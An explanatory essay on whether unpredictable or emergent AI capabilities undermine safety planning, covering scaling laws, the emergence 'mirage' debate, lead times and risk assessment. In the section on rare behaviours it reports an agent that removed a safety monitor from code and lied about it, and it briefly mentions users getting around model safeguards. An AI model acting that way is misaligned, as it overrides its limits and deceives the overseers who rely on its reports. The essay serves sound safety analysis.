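# Whether unpredictable AI capabilities undermine safety planning and risk assessment

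## What does it mean to call an AI capability emergent or unpredictable?

An emergent capability is an ability that larger AI models have and smaller ones lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted. The term comes from research on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Emergence matters for safety planning because safeguards take time to build, and people may be using an unforeseen capability before its safeguard is ready. "Unpredictable" is a looser term. People apply it to abilities whose timing they failed to predict, abilities they never thought to look for, and rare malfunctions. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how developers build language models.

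### From predicting text to doing tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage they call pretraining. They split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, billions of them in a large model) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in 2020, on 300 billion tokens this way.

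Nobody writes rules for grammar or addition into a language model. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) stresses that the model's parts are well understood. An artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on a signal according to a simple function. But nobody can in practice work out from billions of these sums which abilities the whole network will have, so developers find out by testing.

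The most basic test uses the training task itself. Developers hold some text back from training and check how well the model predicts it. Log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss or simply loss, is the average of −ln *p* over the held-back tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take a held-back text of just two tokens:

- Model A gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, so its loss is (0.693 + 1.386) / 2 = 1.04.
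- Model B gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so its loss is (0.223 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.46.

A lower loss is better. Perplexity proper is *e* raised to the power of the loss, about 2.8 for model A and 1.6 for model B. It is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, puts the loss on OpenAI's main evaluation text at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for recent models.

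Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that regularity. In its simplest form it reads

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training the model, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from models they already have. If *b* were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. That is a cut of 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase would buy another 11 per cent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds the condition that developers must increase parameters, data and compute in the right ratios. The pattern has held over a very long stretch: Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* puts it at more than seven orders of magnitude of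 scale.

Kearns attributes much of the AI investment boom of the 2020s to confidence in that curve, and uses data from the research group Epoch AI to show the effect on training. Training compute grew tenfold about every five years before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that practically all language models now use. After that, it grew tenfold about every 1.2 years.

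A loss of 1.04 measures only how well a model predicts text. A scaling law can forecast the next model's loss, but the formula has no term for performance on downstream tasks, the things people want done, such as answering questions in Persian or finding a bug in a program.

A freshly pretrained model is also hard to use. Given a question, it may continue with a second question, because text often does. Post-training is further training that makes the model usable. In fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want; in reinforcement learning, it produces attempts and the training algorithm reinforces the ones that score well. Elicitation is the broader practice of drawing out what a model can do, and some of its methods don't change the model's parameters. For example, a user can put a few solved examples into the prompt, connect the model to a calculator or a web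 browser, or let it use more computation on each answer. OpenAI describes the whole process, in what it admits is a simplification, as one stage that creates latent capabilities and a set of techniques that then elicit them.

The later stages of training quite possibly matter more than pretraining, at least for a while. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI blogger thezvi concludes from OpenAI's published figures that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. This is one reader's interpretation of one company's graph, but if it is even roughly right, anyone who tracked only the loss in those years would have missed most of that progress.

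### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergence" to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877, and then to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity. The term's present use in AI goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which counts an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat near the level of random guessing until the models pass some size, then rises well above that level.

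One of their cases is modified arithmetic, a task from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. The prompt contains five worked problems and an unfinished sixth. The problems are three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications. An arrow replaces the equals sign, and in half of the sub-tasks it means "work out the answer and add one". MERA, a Russian benchmark suite that reuses the task, gives an example with 102 + 435 → 538 and 700 + 20 → 721, where the model must then complete 466 + 214 → with 681. In MERA's version an answer earns a point only if it matches exactly, so 680 scores zero.

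Wei and colleagues plotted the scores of two families of models on this task. The GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Its smaller models scored close to zero as training compute rose from about 2 × 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The score jumped with the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, stayed near zero until they jumped at about 10^23 FLOP.

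One LaMDA model had 29 billion parameters and almost exactly the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, yet it did not show the same jump on modified arithmetic. The threshold of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is therefore specific to GPT-3's data and design, and doesn't apply to modified arithmetic in general. Wei and colleagues make the same point with a later Google model, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which beat random guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as likely reasons, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate the two. The LaMDA results also have too few data points to show how sudden the rise was, since the next model up from the 29-billion one used five times as much compute.

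*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) attributes the jumps to the choice of metric, a claim that researchers still dispute. Others object to the definition of emergence. Berti and colleagues describe a stricter test by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, which requires both a jump on a benchmark and an identified mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. Researchers have never applied that test to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list. The looser definition seems more useful for safety planning, since an ability is just as dangerous when its mechanism is unknown.

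This explains where the term came from, but it does not describe present models. The systems in the 2022 paper struggled with three-digit sums. OpenAI now reports that one of its models answers long-standing open questions in mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

Wei and colleagues write that one cannot predict emergent abilities by "simply" extrapolating from smaller models. This definition rules out only one method of forecasting, so an ability might be emergent and still be predictable by a cleverer method. A capability can also rise smoothly with scale and still surprise everybody because somebody found a better way to prompt the model. "Emergent" and "unpredictable" therefore overlap but don't mean the same thing, and "unpredictable" can refer to at least four separate kinds of ignorance.

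Even when a capability is known, it can be hard to predict when models will acquire it. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When the prompt contained a single example, even the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing. The GPT-3 team suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested a different architecture. PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without that change. The team had a test for the capability but still misjudged what was holding it back. More recently, The Free Press Journal reports, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before an upgraded model began to solve them.

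Developers may not know which capabilities will arrive at all, and they have no test to rerun for an ability nobody has thought of. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as OpenAI's loss keeps falling, but according to The Free Press Journal, he also said that the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is worse than not knowing when a capability will arrive, because a developer waiting for a model to solve a particular problem can try that problem on every new model.

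People can get more out of a finished model by changing how they prompt it. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, without changing its parameters. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, this beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only once LaMDA reached 68 billion parameters. Anyone who tested the 68-billion-parameter model before trying the technique would have underestimated what it could already do. The model's loss would not have shown the error either. Mint's *Explained* reports Pachocki's own caveat that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capabilities drastically but does not change perplexity.

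It can be hard to predict how often a rare behaviour will occur in use. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 99 times out of 100, but if the public holds a million conversations a day with the chatbot, the answer will appear about ten times a day. Testers would need roughly 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, assuming their conversations resemble the public's. OpenAI said in October 2026 that an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). One such incident doesn't establish a rate either, because that would also require knowing how many times the agent ran without doing this.

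### Ability, tendency and harm

Not knowing how often something happens is a problem about what a model tends to do, while the other three concern what it can do. Scale can affect the two differently. Wei and colleagues cite the result that GPT-3 models became more likely to repeat common human falsehoods as they grew, which does not show that the larger models had learned fewer facts. They also cite work in which larger models could produce more toxic text, and in which a prompt containing examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour reduced it. Presumably the models could still write toxic text when given that prompt, but were less likely to do so.

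Even measuring a capability is hard, because testers observe scores and have to infer the capability behind them. Kearns lists the ways this inference fails. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score, and trivial edits, such as changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can shift results substantially. A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because it shows only that the model failed when prompted in one way, as in the chain-of-thought case.

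An AI system's abilities do not alone determine how much harm it causes. The same ability to find flaws in software can help a company patch them or help an intruder break in, and the damage depends on who has access, what safeguards are in place and how fast the defenders work. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes usefulness and risk as closely intertwined, with large gains in performance amplifying potential risks. However, emergence and risk do not always go together. Modified arithmetic was about as clear a case of emergence as there is, and it threatened nobody. Larger models also memorise more of their training data, including private details, and that risk can grow with scale whether or not any score jumps.

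## Why would unpredictable capabilities undermine safety planning?

A safeguard is only useful if it is working before somebody needs it. A developer who knows that next year's model will be able to break into computer networks can spend the year preparing, but one who finds out from a victim has no time to prepare at all. The argument that unpredictable capabilities undermine safety planning is a general version of this worry:

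1. Safeguards must match the capabilities that a model has.
2. Safeguards take time to build.
3. Some dangerous capabilities are impossible to foresee from earlier models.
4. So safeguards will sometimes be missing when people need them.

Safeguards have to match the capabilities they guard against, so a developer has to know what a model can do before choosing what to build. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, for example, won't stop a model from breaking into a bank. This premise is mostly a matter of logic, though some safeguards, such as limiting who can use a model, help against many capabilities at once. The claim that safeguards take time is empirical, and hardly anyone disputes it. Most of the disagreement is about whether developers will fail to foresee some dangerous capabilities, which is also an empirical question. A single unforeseen dangerous capability would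 make that premise true, but a planner needs to know how often this happens and how bad the results are.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a developer who discovers an unforeseen capability during testing can hold the model back until the safeguard is ready. The argument also needs the premise, usually unstated, that a model will sometimes be in use or stolen before anyone has noticed the capability and dealt with it.

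Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment a safeguard must be working. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build. If a forecast gives nine months' warning, the developer has three months to spare. If tests reveal the capability two weeks before release, the developer must either delay by five and a half months or release the model without the safeguard. If users discover the capability after release, the lead time is zero, and the public goes unprotected for six months unless the developer can withdraw the model.

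### How well the premises hold up

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), Steinhardt estimated that new AI capabilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. He noted that the coronavirus pandemic took over a year to get a full policy response, and that climate change still hadn't received one after decades of effort. AI developers are also slow to change course, because many products depend on the same few large models and it is hard to change what those models learn from. Steinhardt advised starting to think a decade ahead.

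Steinhardt's range of six months to five years is wide and based on a handful of examples. At the slow end, a reasonably quick regulator could keep up. But keeping up has probably not become easier since. Bengio and colleagues describe the best AI systems as improving significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's loss is highly predictable but its specific abilities are not. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8 per cent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 per cent.

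Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting AI capabilities to predicting the weather, which is harder for a given day than for a seasonal average. Suppose a thousand tasks each jump from complete failure to complete success at a different model size. The average score would rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point and look smooth on a graph, but nobody could tell from the graph which task models would succeed at next.

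The 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8 per cent gave some warning of the later addition scores. But a score that low is easy to dismiss, and the next model in the series was over thirteen times larger. Ganguli and colleagues infer that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. This is plausible, but their examples of abrupt jumps are arithmetic, exam questions and short programs.

They also argue that scaling laws attract investment by making a model's loss predictable. This investment speeds up development, but it is hard to prepare for what developers produce because specific abilities remain unpredictable.

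Testing may also fail to reveal capabilities that forecasting misses. Ganguli and colleagues describe how the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *AI governance challenges part 1*, uses lying as an example: one lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers cover only those hundred situations.

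Testers also don't know how many capabilities they are looking for. The Centre for Future Generations compares them to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are, with users left to find the rest. After ChatGPT's release, for example, two researchers found that it defined the word "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a request that no sensible list of tests would have included.

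The Centre for Future Generations concludes that policies based on testing for listed capabilities, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are not enough, and it suggests adding measures such as legal liability and hardware controls. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a hundred honest answers from a model in testing are still evidence of its honesty, even if they aren't proof. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall down either. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful but no information about what to be careful about, and they pay only after the harm has occurred.

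*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds the premise that models are released or copied before anyone has dealt with their capabilities. The white paper, whose 24 authors include some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argues that unexpected capabilities make two other problems worse. First, users already find ways around the safeguards on released models, and a developer can't tailor a safeguard to a capability it doesn't know about. Second, models spread, so a developer may learn how important it was to keep a model private only after other people have copied it.

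This can happen quickly. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the parameters needed to run it. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. But other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical.

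### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable.

Rules based on training compute show how acting early can go wrong. Some governance schemes put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of compute to train. Developers then found they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a training-compute threshold doesn't cover. Waiting has a less visible drawback, which is that much of the evidence never reaches the people waiting for it, because developers keep a lot of what they know about their models private. A company that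 delays a release for more tests also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), linked the dilemma to sudden leaps in capability, which could make it impossible to reduce a risk by the time the evidence arrived. The 2026 version depends only on evidence emerging more slowly than AI develops, which seems a stronger argument. Even if every capability improved smoothly, a government that needed three years to gather evidence and pass a law would be regulating models that most people no longer used.

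### What breaks in a risk assessment

Other industries have managed risk for a long time, and they have standards for doing it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, went through the usual steps to see where advanced AI causes trouble. In simplified form, an organisation identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, chooses controls, and decides whether to accept the risk that remains. What goes wrong depends on what nobody can predict:

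| What nobody can predict | Identify hazards | Estimate likelihood and severity | Choose controls | Accept what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a known capability will arrive | Works | Likelihood depends on an unknown date | The right control may be late | The decision may not hold for the next model |
| Which capabilities will arrive | The hazard is not on the list | No estimate | Only general controls help | The organisation accepts a risk without knowing it |
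| What people will later get out of a finished model | Works for known techniques only | The estimate is too low | Controls fit the model as tested | The decision needs repeating after release |
| How often a rare behaviour will occur | Works if somebody has thought of the behaviour | Severity may be clear, but frequency is not | Hard to tell whether a control has worked | No reliable rate to compare with a limit |

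Engineers often look for hazards in an industrial plant by going through the design and asking what would happen if there were more of something, less of it, or none. This method looks for departures from what the designers intended, so it is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody designed most of its abilities one by one. Records of past accidents help only a little. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which favour the events that get the most attention, and an accident without precedent won't be in any of them.

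The estimates suffer to very different degrees. In simple cases,

chance of harm = chance that the model has the capability × chance of harm if it does

If the chance of harm is 2 per cent a year once a model has some capability, and the chance of the next model having it is between 10 and 90 per cent, the risk is between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent a year. A planner can work with that ninefold range by preparing for the higher figure. But a capability that nobody has thought of doesn't appear in the calculation, so the estimate of total risk is too low by an unknown amount.

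Choosing controls would be difficult even with a complete list of hazards. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards are too new for anyone to have much evidence of how well they work in practice.

The last step is to compare the remaining risk with a limit. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody could confirm that just by watching aeroplanes, because it would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure to be 95 per cent confident. Engineers can instead break a machine into parts and study how each one fails. Researchers can't yet do the same for a language model, because they don't know how to separate the knowledge spread across its parameters.

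AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of estimating the probability of disaster. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds are easier to test than a probability, but they don't account for how likely anyone is to use the capability for harm, and they cover only the capabilities that someone thought to include.

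### Is an upper bound enough?

A safety plan needs an upper bound on what the next model can do, not an exact forecast, just as people building a flood wall need to know how high the river could get but not when it will rise. Unforeseen capabilities will still appear, but safeguards that can handle anything up to that bound will protect against them.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. The companies prepared for the worst result consistent with their tests. This approach works well when the timing is uncertain, because it hardly matters when a capability arrives if the safeguard is already in place. But the companies could only take it because they had already listed biological weapons as a risk.

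The flood wall analogy also makes the problem look easier than it is, because builders can measure both the wall and the water in metres, and AI has no such common unit. Planners can infer little about how much a model would help a poisoner from a ceiling on its loss or task length alone. It is an empirical question whether trends across models can provide a more useful ceiling.

A bound on the capabilities of a model as released can also become outdated as elicitation improves. Anderljung and colleagues mention, for example, that people have used language models to search for better prompts. A valid bound has to allow for such methods and for others not yet invented.

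However, an upper bound on a model's capabilities stops being useful if it is too loose. "No better at hacking than the best human hacker" may well be true of a new model, but then the developer needs safeguards that would stop the best human hacker, and those may not exist. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, a summary of reporting by Axios, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have worried that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. This account is second-hand, but if the employees are right, even a correct bound wouldn't give the companies a safe way to release those models widely. It would only show that they should restrict or withhold them.

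A developer can also create a bound by scaling up in smaller steps. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that standards could limit a new model's training compute to some multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe. Steinhardt noted that arithmetic emerged in GPT-3 over a thirtyfold increase in size. If each model could be at most three times larger than the last, developers would have needed about three steps to reach that size, and they could have run tests after each one. A capability could still appear within a single step, and a limit on training compute wouldn't stop people from finding better prompts. But smaller steps make it more likely that someone notices a capability while test scores are still low.

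The most promising safeguards against capabilities that nobody has thought of are those that don't depend on the capability. Developers can release a model to a small group first, or check who their customers are, without knowing exactly what they are guarding against. This weakens the premise that safeguards must match capabilities. But such measures also keep out harmless users, which gives developers a reason to relax them when nothing seems to be going wrong.

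### Is a fast response enough?

Nobody predicts every bug in a web browser. Its makers wait for reports and send out fixes, and this works well enough that most people never think about it. Perhaps AI developers could do the same, and stop worrying about forecasts. For that to work, one of two things has to be true. Either people can undo the harm, or

time to notice + time to respond < time until serious harm

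Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, and an update causes it to give bad tax advice. Users complain within a week, the company restores the old version the next day, and the users correct their tax returns. Foreseeing the problem would have helped, but it wasn't necessary.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers prepare for unpredictable capabilities by repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and by keeping the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. They add that developers should avoid uses where sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous. If a hospital couldn't function without a model, for example, the developer would have a reason to leave it running even if it was faulty.

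Noticing a problem may take longer than fixing it. If checks happen every three months, a problem that starts on a random day will go an average of six weeks before the next check, unless somebody reports it first. Outsiders may take much longer to find out. Inc. Russia describes a letter to the British prime minister from the leaders of the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. They warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn about new capabilities very late, which would delay any response by regulators.

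Speed matters less when people can repair the damage. If an AI system takes a website down in seconds, its owners can restore it. If a harm is irreversible but slow, people can still limit it if they notice early enough. Responding afterward is inadequate when harm is both fast and irreversible. An attack that cuts off a hospital's power can kill patients within hours. Once someone has a workable recipe for a dangerous pathogen, blocking the model's next answer doesn't take the recipe away. Safeguards against harms like these must be in place beforehand, so the plan needs either foresight or an upper bound on the system's capabilities.

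Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes AI cheaper to use and lets outside researchers study it. But developers can't recall the weights afterwards, so if a dangerous capability is discovered after release, they effectively can never contain it. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. Developers can lose control of a private model in the same way if someone steals its weights, even before release.

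Unpredictable capabilities also undermine the upper bound that developers set on what a model can do. If someone finds a better way to draw out a dangerous capability two years after a model's weights are published, it will work on every copy that people have kept. A company that runs its model on its own servers can reassess it and change the safeguards, but a company that has published the weights has to get the bound right for as long as the copies last. That may be easy for a weak model, but for a model near the limit of what developers have tested, the company has to guess what future techniques could draw out.

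The remaining option is to protect the likely targets. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model might exploit, and governments can control the materials needed for a biological attack. These defences work even against a model that nobody can withdraw, but they also take time to build, and they depend on far more people than a filter on a company's own servers does.

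## Are sudden jumps in capability real, or produced by how performance is measured?

In the graphs that Wei and colleagues collected, scores stay flat and then rise sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric, or marking rule, had produced many of these jumps. On their account, models get steadily better at each small part of a task, but all-or-nothing marking makes this progress look sudden. Other researchers have since found jumps that remain under gentler marking. The dispute matters less for safety planning than it might seem, because many of the harms people worry about are themselves all-or-nothing.

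### How steady progress can look like a jump

If a task requires ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
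| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The big improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 per step raises the success rate to only 11 per cent. The smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 49 percentage points. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

The mathematical model that Schaeffer and colleagues use is the same calculation with a scaling law attached. They write the law in terms of a model's number of parameters, *N*, instead of its training compute:

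loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so bigger models have lower loss. Since the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, that probability is *p* = e^(−loss). If the correct answer is *k* tokens long and only an exact match earns a point, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*k* = e^(−*k* × loss)

If the loss per token on a ten-token answer halves with each new model, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, accuracy rises from 0.03 per cent to 2, 14, 37 and 61 per cent. Token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, changes more gradually. It is roughly *k*(1 − *p*), where *k* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p* is the probability of getting each one right, so it falls in proportion to the error rate and gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

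Short tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the ten-step task about once in 1,024 attempts, so on a test of 100 problems it will score zero about nine times out of ten. A test that short can't reliably distinguish low ability from none. Wide gaps between model sizes, like those in the LaMDA results, can also make a gradual rise look sudden.

The assumption that errors are independent is false, as the paper states, and this can greatly change the completion rate. A model that gets every step right on half the tasks and every step wrong on the rest also gets half of all steps right, but it completes half the tasks instead of one in 1,024. The formula shows how smooth progress could produce a jump, but it shouldn't be used to predict what a particular model will do.

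### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, scores jumped as model size increased when they required an exact match, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by token edit distance. When they tested the models on more problems, even the smallest got more answers exactly right than chance would explain. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*k* predicts.

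This is good evidence that exact matching exaggerated the jump in arithmetic. But four models provide little evidence that the curve is smooth, especially since the largest was 26 times the size of the second largest.

For other families of models, they mostly had to rely on published scores from BIG-Bench, the source of the modified arithmetic task. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a change in the model, it should appear under any reasonable metric. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Two of them accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases on Jason Wei's hand-compiled list: exact string match, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench scores use those two metrics, since a widely used metric will show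 more jumps of every kind.

Multiple-choice grade can produce a jump even when the answer is a single letter. Suppose a question has two options and a model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Its grade goes from zero to full marks, but its Brier score, where lower is better, falls only from 0.52 to 0.48. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score for the LaMDA models, whose answers were available, the jumps disappeared.

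Chance may explain some of the jumps too. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, there are some 88,000 combinations to search for a striking graph. (The paper gives the number as about a million, which looks like a slip.)

The last test was to create jumps on purpose, in vision models, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt change:

- They trained networks of various sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly with size, but when they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped.
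- They trained Transformers to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but a jump appeared when a network had to get several characters right in a row to earn a point.
- They got a similar result with handwritten digits and an older type of network.

These experiments prove that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but they can't show that it produced all the jumps in language models. The paper states that it does not rule out real emergent abilities.

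### Jumps that survive gentler marking

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that a change of metric wouldn't remove. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They ran these copies on 12 tests and plotted the scores against loss instead of model size.

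On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option exam questions on subjects from history to law; C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam; and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

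Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and the turning point remained. They also think that Schaeffer's team misinterpreted the Brier score. Suppose a test has four options per question and each letter is correct equally often. A model that always answers A with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, and only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge. On Du and colleagues' reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, so the jump would reappear. That reading is less secure than their point that the Brier score can improve without any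 gain in knowledge, because it depends on their guess about how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores.

Du and colleagues found that scores stay at chance level until a model's loss drops below 2.2, then climb gradually. This climb is not much easier to forecast than a sudden jump, because the earlier scores don't show when it will start. Someone who already knew the threshold could watch the loss approach it, but Du and colleagues found it only by training models past it. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't apply to models trained on different text, because their losses aren't directly comparable.

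A benchmark score can also stay flat while performance on its individual questions changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 56 models to MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions got worse before it got better, while performance on easy questions improved, declined, then improved again. For a while the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly moved. The score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve again.

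One of the hard questions is about where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave that option an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question without the negation, which makes them worse at the real one until they also learn to account for the negation.

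Some of this pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo ranked the questions by how well the models below the threshold had done on them, and plotted the trends for those same models. If models simply become more confident in their guesses as they grow, the questions they happen to guess correctly will be ranked as easy and show improving performance, while the ones they guess wrongly will be ranked as hard and show worsening performance. The later upturns are harder to explain this way.

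They also tried their own continuous metric, based on the probability a model assigns to the correct option. It smoothed out the jump on a set of questions in Persian, but scores on MMLU and a set of multiple-choice arithmetic problems still rose sharply.

Wu and Lo then fit separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two to predict the rise. This worked better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to the overall score. However, they chose the threshold by eye from a graph that included the larger models, and they chose the shapes of their curves to suit a pattern they had already seen. A developer with only the smaller models could not make either choice this way.

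### One training run at each size

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size, because training a large model repeatedly would cost too much. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of very small models instead. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers to see if they had learned a general method. The study used 200 seeds for each size.

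At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters: some runs managed the longer sums and others did badly. Successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, once the models had three layers (or two "heads" per layer in the experiments that varied width). After that, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually with size. The most common result jumped at a much larger size, when success became more common than failure.

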